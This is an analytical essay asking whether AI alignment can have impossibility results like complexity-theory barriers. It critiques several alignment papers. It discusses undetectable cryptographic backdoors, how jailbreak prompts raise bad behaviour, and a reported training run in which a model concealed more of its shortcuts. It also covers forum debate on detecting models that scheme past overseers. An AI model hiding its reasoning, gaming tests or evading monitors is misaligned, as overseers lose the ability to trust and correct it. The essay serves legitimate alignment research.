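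There are two good reasons to expect alignment to be harder to verify than a sorting program. "The output contains the same items in increasing order" is easy to formalize, but nobody has a formal statement of "do what the user intends". Training also produces billions of weights without an argument for why they work. The proofs of Rice's theorem and NP-completeness don't depend on either fact.

The theorems matter more for an inspector who has to judge systems that other people built, perhaps dishonestly. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes a system with a hidden backdoor that depends on the secret key of a pseudorandom function. Finding the backdoor would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. But the inspector could refuse any system that came without a proof of safety. Checking a formal proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the inspector wouldn't need a method that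 works on every system.

### The Alignment Trap and the Alignment Trilemma

Yao makes the much stronger claim that five independent lines of proof show that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. One line begins with a theorem that the safe settings of a neural network's weights have measure zero, meaning they fill no volume in the space of all settings. Yao infers that training will almost never find a safe setting.

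This inference is mistaken, because training doesn't pick weights at random. The function (w − 3)² has its minimum at the single point w = 3, which has measure zero. Gradient descent starting at w = 0 can halve its distance to the minimum at every step, which brings it within 0.000003 after 20 steps. That is close enough if safety allows some margin for error.

To support the inference, Yao assumes that the safe set's dimension is lower than that of the space of weights by more than one, and that training follows a generic path through that space. The first assumption doesn't follow from the safe set having measure zero. A wall with no thickness has no volume, but someone walking across the room will still run into it. The second assumption leaves out the purpose of training, which is to steer the weights toward a chosen goal.

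The proof of the measure-zero theorem is also flawed. Yao calls a network safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and notes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. If ε is 0.1 and some network has a margin of 0.3, all networks with nearly the same weights are also safe, and together they fill a positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, so a few hundred random draws would usually be enough to find one.

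Another of Yao's theorems is that if only one of the possible functions of m inputs is safe, the safe fraction is tiny. The function that adds two numbers correctly is also a tiny fraction of the possible functions, but engineers easily build circuits for it, so rarity alone doesn't show that a safe function is hard to build.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a narrower claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. According to their "Alignment Trilemma", this method can't simultaneously represent the full diversity of human values, withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs, and run in polynomial time. For a global population, they find that the number of operations grows at least as fast as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed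 to describe the context. At d = 100, that is about 10^30 operations. They argue that current systems don't represent everyone because developers collect thousands of judgements from similar people, when they would need tens of millions.

The complaint about narrow samples of people is reasonable whether or not the theorem holds. But worst-case bounds on learning commonly grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A similar bound applies to learning an arbitrary function of a photograph with thousands of pixels, yet neural networks recognize objects very well, because real images and the categories people use have a lot of structure. A proof that human feedback must fail in practice would have to show that people's preferences lack such structure.

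## What the cases share and whether alignment could have such results

Every barrier described so far limits what people can conclude from a restricted set of facts. For P versus NP, these are facts that hold with any oracle, or properties that an efficient algorithm can check. In alignment, they are a person's behaviour, people's ratings of a system's answers, or a system's outputs on a finite set of tests.

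The theorems are proved in three ways. Some proofs use a counter-model. Others show that a successful argument would also achieve something people believe to be impossible. The rest calculate the most a method can achieve and compare that with what the problem requires.

| Barrier | Methods it excludes | Type of proof | Assumptions | What it leaves open | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativization (Baker and colleagues) | Proofs about P versus NP that work with any oracle | Counter-model: two oracles with opposite answers | None | Proofs that use the inner workings of computation | Interactive proofs avoided it around 1990; P versus NP is open |
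| Natural proofs (Razborov and Rudich) | Circuit lower bounds from a common, easily checked property | Consequence: the proof would break pseudorandom generators | Strong generators exist | Diagonalization; rare or hard-to-check properties | Williams avoided it for ACC circuits; P versus NP is open |
| Algebrization (Aaronson and Wigderson) | Proofs about P versus NP that still work with low-degree extensions | Counter-model: stronger oracles | None | Facts that fail for these oracles too | Others repaired the definition; P versus NP is open |
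| Averaged Navier–Stokes (Tao) | Proofs of global regularity from the energy identity and standard upper bounds | Counter-model: an altered equation that blows up | None | Finer properties of the equation; proofs of blowup | Global regularity is false |
| Algebraic natural proofs | Proofs of VP ≠ VNP by an easily computed test of coefficients | Consequence: the test would tell easy polynomials from random ones | No efficient test can do this | Diagonalization | Proofs ending in a diagonalization showed VP ≠ VNP |
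| Limit on Geometric Complexity Theory | Looking for a symmetry type that only the permanent has | Count: no bound above n^25 | None | Counting how often each type occurs | The successful proofs took another route |
| Limits on Coppersmith–Winograd methods | Fast matrix multiplication from certain starting tables | Count: no exponent below fixed values such as 2.168 | None | Other starting points | Polynomial multiplication gave 9/4, the true exponent |
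| Limit at 9/4 (Amanov and colleagues) | Any combination of five ingredients | Count: a score that no step can raise | None | Any other ingredient | 9/4 turned out to be the true exponent |
| Inferring values (Armstrong and Mindermann) | Learning goals from behaviour, with or without a preference for simplicity | Counter-model: different goals, same behaviour | A conjecture, for the part about simplicity | Assumptions about rationality; looking inside | Others showed that wrong assumptions can cause large errors |
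| Honest answers (Friedl and colleagues) | Training that scores only answers and favours no solution among the best | Counter-model: a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict | The evaluator errs outside training | Methods that favour honesty or look inside | None yet |
| Agreement (Nayebi) | Message exchanges that must settle every value | Count: bits grow with the number of values | Unrelated, worst-case values | Values that follow from shared principles | The proof does not support the factor of N² |
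| Checking all inputs (Agarwal) | Checks that are sound, complete and fast | Consequence: they would solve NP problems quickly | P ≠ NP | Giving up one property; systems designed for proof | None yet |

A counter-model indicates what a failed strategy is missing, because a successful method has to use something that distinguishes the counter-model from the real case. In the example of Ann and the stairs, that is an assumption about rationality or information about how Ann decides.

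A barrier based on an unwelcome consequence is only as reliable as the belief behind it. If P equalled NP, strong pseudorandom generators would not exist and Agarwal's trilemma would fail, so two rows of the table would lose their support.

A count becomes useful when someone knows how much a method has to achieve. The n^25 limit ended one plan because Valiant's conjecture requires a bound above every polynomial. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many unrelated values people hold, so Nayebi's count does not yet exclude any practical method. (The score behind the 9/4 limit is both a count and a counter-model.)

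### The case for looking for alignment barriers

Complexity theorists have learned a lot by asking why their problems are hard. Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, offered this as an example for alignment researchers. He would not bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he argued that fields advance through partly right ideas and through studying the structure of their problems.

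A commenter on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* objected that research can also end in a proof that a problem has no solution. One example the commenter gave is the CAP theorem, which is about data stored on several computers. Suppose a bank keeps the same accounts on servers in London and Tokyo, and the link between them fails. A customer withdraws money in London and then asks for the balance in Tokyo. The Tokyo server can give an out-of-date balance or refuse to answer, and no design avoids both. Knowing this, engineers choose the fault their customers can more easily tolerate.

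Another example is the Abel–Ruffini theorem, which shows that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. The equation x^5 − x − 1 = 0 has a solution that no such formula can express. But anyone who needs its numerical value can calculate it with Newton's method instead. Three rounds, starting from 1.2, give 1.16730398, which is correct to eight decimal places.

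Some alignment results have a similar form to the CAP theorem. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a proof that no way of combining people's preferences can meet several natural fairness and independence conditions under realistic limits on learning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem showing that repeatedly curating a model's training data can't achieve diversity, fairness and stability together. If a developer has to give up one of these properties, it is better to choose which one.

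A second reader replied that nobody had proofs against the approaches Shimi discussed, as there are for P versus NP. But both readers agreed that proving a particular technique cannot solve alignment would be useful. The first added that if a whole community assumes a problem is solvable, at least a few people should try to prove the opposite. A flawed idea about aligning very capable AI could harm everyone, whereas a start-up built on a flawed idea harms few people.

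Barriers could also save a lot of work. Counterexamples to the main families of proposals applied to about 90% of the entries in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest. With a clear property to check, many contestants could have rejected their own ideas in an afternoon.

A barrier can be informative even if people expect to get past it. In *The QMA Singularity*, Aaronson describes one he proved in 2008. QMA is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a quantum computer can check, with a small chance of error, when given a suitable quantum state. Nobody knows whether the check can always be redesigned so that it never rejects a suitable state. Aaronson found a quantum oracle for which it can't, so any proof that it always can must use some fact that this oracle makes false. He calls this "not at all an insuperable barrier", but says that it taught researchers something.

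### Whether messy networks rule such theorems out

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers handing alignment research over to AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, asked in a comment how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. Training works when people can check whether the system has solved a problem. He expected that without such a check, the system would learn to exploit flaws in their judgement. He suspected that a long plan with no simple answer to this question was like a perpetual motion machine so complicated that its inventor had lost track of how conservation laws applied.

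A commenter called Noosphere in the thread, apparently the LessWrong user Noosphere89, did not expect anyone to prove theorems that rule out alignment plans the way thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. Neural networks are so messy and can represent so many functions that their behaviour is extremely hard to bound. This difficulty prevents people from proving that any but the simplest networks are safe, and Noosphere argued that it would equally prevent them from proving what an AI can't be aligned to. Noosphere added that there is vastly more evidence for the laws of thermodynamics than for any claim that an alignment proposal is impossible.

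Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had compared only the style of the plans and had not said that any law forbids safe AI. That is a fair reading of his comment, but it doesn't answer the argument about messy networks.

The argument is strong against theorems about a particular trained network, but proving a barrier usually doesn't require analyzing one. The person proving it chooses the counter-model, which is easier to build from components that can represent almost anything. For example, nobody can prove much about what small circuits can't compute, which is why P versus NP is hard. But small circuits can apparently compute functions that look random, and the natural proofs barrier depends on this. Similarly, Katz and his colleagues could prove that checking neural networks is NP-complete because networks can imitate logic gates.

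Noosphere's argument is stronger when the question is whether training would ever produce the counter-model. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which catastrophic outcomes are possible for a wide class of alignment tests, even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees. It does not show that these outcomes are likely. One could try to estimate how likely they are by assuming that training favours functions with short descriptions, but a description's length depends on the language. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, a harmful function that takes 1,000 bits in one programming language has a probability of about 2^(−1,000). Another language might have a built-in command that describes the same function in two bits, making the probability about 1/4. The paper concludes that a stronger result would need an assumption about the language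 that training effectively uses, and nobody knows how to establish one for real networks.

### How alignment techniques differ from proofs

P versus NP has had the same precise statement since the 1970s. Kolokolova describes how mathematicians try to prove a statement, then its negation, and after failing at both, look for an explanation. Alignment researchers can't follow this sequence because they have no agreed statement to prove or disprove. If someone proves a barrier for one definition of alignment, a researcher can reasonably reply that the definition was wrong.

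Complexity theorists also know how some of their problems are related. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that a suitably strong form of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP. For most formal models of alignment, nobody can state a comparable implication from a theorem in the model to a real system.

Another difference is that a proof has to cover every case, while an alignment technique might work without anyone being able to prove that it does. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but engineers routinely run solvers on formulas with millions of variables, because formulas from applications such as chip design have a lot of structure. Similarly, an alignment technique might work in practice even if a barrier ruled out a guarantee. Good average behaviour may be enough for a system that answers one question at a time, but it is less reassuring for one that searches through a billion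 plans, since the search can turn up the rare plans that fool people.

Developers also combine methods. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous plans. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1%. But if all three depend on the same human judgement, they may miss the same plans, in which case the combination still misses 10%. Proving a barrier for each check separately does not show which of these cases applies.

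Combining safe parts can also create new problems. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* sketches a system that imitates a top researcher working for three months. Many copies would together build an imitation of someone working for six months, and so on up to decades. A commenter objected that some computations need many steps in sequence, so extra copies working side by side can't speed them up much. For example, nobody knows a fast way to apply a good scrambling function a million times in a row, however many computers share the work. One could instead give each copy a tiny task, such as the work of a single logic gate, but the whole system could still be harmful, just as a program made of harmless instructions can be.

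The post's author replied that the scheme was only an illustration and probably very inefficient, and that developers would more likely train each generation of AI on tasks with checkable answers. So even a theorem against the scheme would not have affected the author's main plan. Proofs are harder to adapt, because a barrier applies to every variation of a proof that keeps the property defining the barrier.

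### What a useful alignment barrier would need

The mathematical cases suggest what to look for in an alignment barrier:

- Researchers can check whether a technique has the property that defines the excluded family, and combining techniques with the property gives another technique with it.
- The theorem includes a formal version of the hard case.
- Its assumptions about people, training and attackers are realistic.
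- It is clear what a technique would need in order to avoid the barrier.

Relativization meets the first condition well, since a combination of relativizing proofs also relativizes. For alignment, a promising property is that a technique uses only people's verdicts on a system's outputs, because any combination of such techniques also uses only those verdicts. Friedl and colleagues give a formal hard case for techniques of this kind, but their theorem also requires that training favour no solution over another with the same score.

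*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* starts from a property that is easier to check. A training method preserves support if every answer possible before training is still possible afterwards. One common method rewards answers that people like and penalizes the model for moving far from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, an answer whose reward is 10 points lower becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, but its probability never reaches zero.

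A very small probability can still matter if an attacker can raise it. *Beyond the Black Box* reports theoretical work from 2024 implying that methods which weaken bad behaviour without removing it can't guarantee safety against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Suppose a model acts like a mixture of a good writer and a bad one, and the bad writer starts with a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that the bad writer is twice as likely as the good one to produce each sentence of an attacker's prompt. After 20 sentences, the odds of the bad writer have grown by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, so the two writers are about equally likely. If training made the bad writer a thousand times less likely at the start, the attacker would need only ten more sentences.

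This argument meets the first condition and shows several ways to avoid its conclusion. Developers could remove the behaviour completely, limit the length of prompts, or add a filter outside the model, although the 2026 paper also derives limits for filters with bounded computing power. The argument's assumptions are realistic only to the extent that real models resemble such mixtures. It mainly concerns security against malicious users, so it doesn't address the hard case, where the system may mislead people who are using it as intended.

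Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide a behaviour in a model so that no efficient test will detect it, but this doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such hidden behaviour.

Other results help most when they change what developers try to build. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for systems that decide whether to let AI agents act. It cites a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports* arguing that machines that always halt avoid the undecidability of alignment. If a machine must stop within a fixed number of steps, a checker can run it on a given input to see what it does. Developers would still have to deal with the number of possible inputs, but they would know which design choice to reconsider.

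*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* suggests quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, as a possible way to avoid its own negative results. An ordinary optimizer picks the plan with the highest score. A quantilizer draws plans from a trusted source, such as plans that people would make, and picks one at random from, say, the top-scoring 1%. If one in a million plans from the source would be disastrous, a quantilizer with that 1% cutoff picks a disastrous plan with probability at most one in 10,000, even if every disastrous plan gets a top score. The developer gives up some performance for that limit and still has to find a safe enough source of plans.

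### What experiments can show

Developers can also learn that a method fails by trying it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

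*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

These experiments address what training favours when several solutions would score well, a question Friedl and colleagues leave open. A model can reduce a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. A model trained on test-like cases can learn to behave well in general or only in similar cases. A theorem can show that both outcomes are compatible with a high score, but finding how often each occurs requires experiments.

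Neither experiment excludes a whole family of methods. A different model or penalty might give another result, and nobody can test techniques that don't exist yet. The experiments also relied on an independent way to recognize misbehaviour. Counting unmentioned shortcuts, for example, requires a way to spot them without the model's explanation, and people may have no such check in the hard case.

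Commenters on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* discussed what to do after detecting signs that a model is scheming, or hiding its real goals to get past its overseers. One thought that training against the signs would mostly produce a better schemer. Another suggested using the detector only to reject models, then training a new one by a different method. Suppose half of all training runs produce a schemer, and the detector catches 90% of schemers with no false alarms. Of 100 models, 50 honest ones and 5 schemers would pass, so about 9% of the accepted models would be schemers. If developers instead trained every schemer until the detector stopped flagging it, all 100 models could pass and half might still be schemers.

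Rejection gets less reliable if developers keep adjusting their methods until a model passes, because they may select methods that produce schemers the detector misses. The commenter who expected training to produce better schemers also doubted that developers could tell whether they had made progress or only trained the signal away. Google's result supports this worry for penalties on written reasoning. It also suggests that a theorem could distinguish techniques by whether they train the system on the same signal that people rely on to detect misbehaviour.

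### What a long record of failure would show

Gasarch raised a related question on the blog Computational Complexity in October 2026. He wrote that what mathematicians really want to prove is that known techniques won't solve a problem. He asked whether we can assume that known techniques won't solve a problem if AI has worked on it for ten years without success. His answer is "Probably not", because AI may not find every connection between the parts of mathematics in ten years, or ever. Companies might also stop working on mathematics, since mathematicians are a small market.

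Ten years of failure would be stronger evidence that known techniques aren't enough if AI searched more thoroughly. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that known techniques are enough. If AI had a 50% probability of finding an existing solution within ten years, the chance that known techniques are enough would fall to 33% after ten years of failure. If AI had a 90% probability of finding one, that chance would fall to 9%. The evidence would be much weaker if the companies gave up after two years.

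Gasarch's own forecasts are a reason for caution. In January 2026 he expected that proving the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim that certain approximations are hard to compute, would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took about seven months.

It is also hard to say which techniques count as known. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur as saying that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford says in the same report that P versus NP will still need new methods. If AI invents techniques as it works, ten years of failure would be evidence against some of those too. But nobody could list which techniques had failed, whereas a barrier result specifies exactly which arguments it covers.

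A long record of attempts would be even harder to interpret in alignment. When AI produces a wrong proof, a computer can reject it, so mathematicians know that the attempt failed. In the hard case, a failed alignment method might produce a system that people rate highly, and they would record the method as a success.
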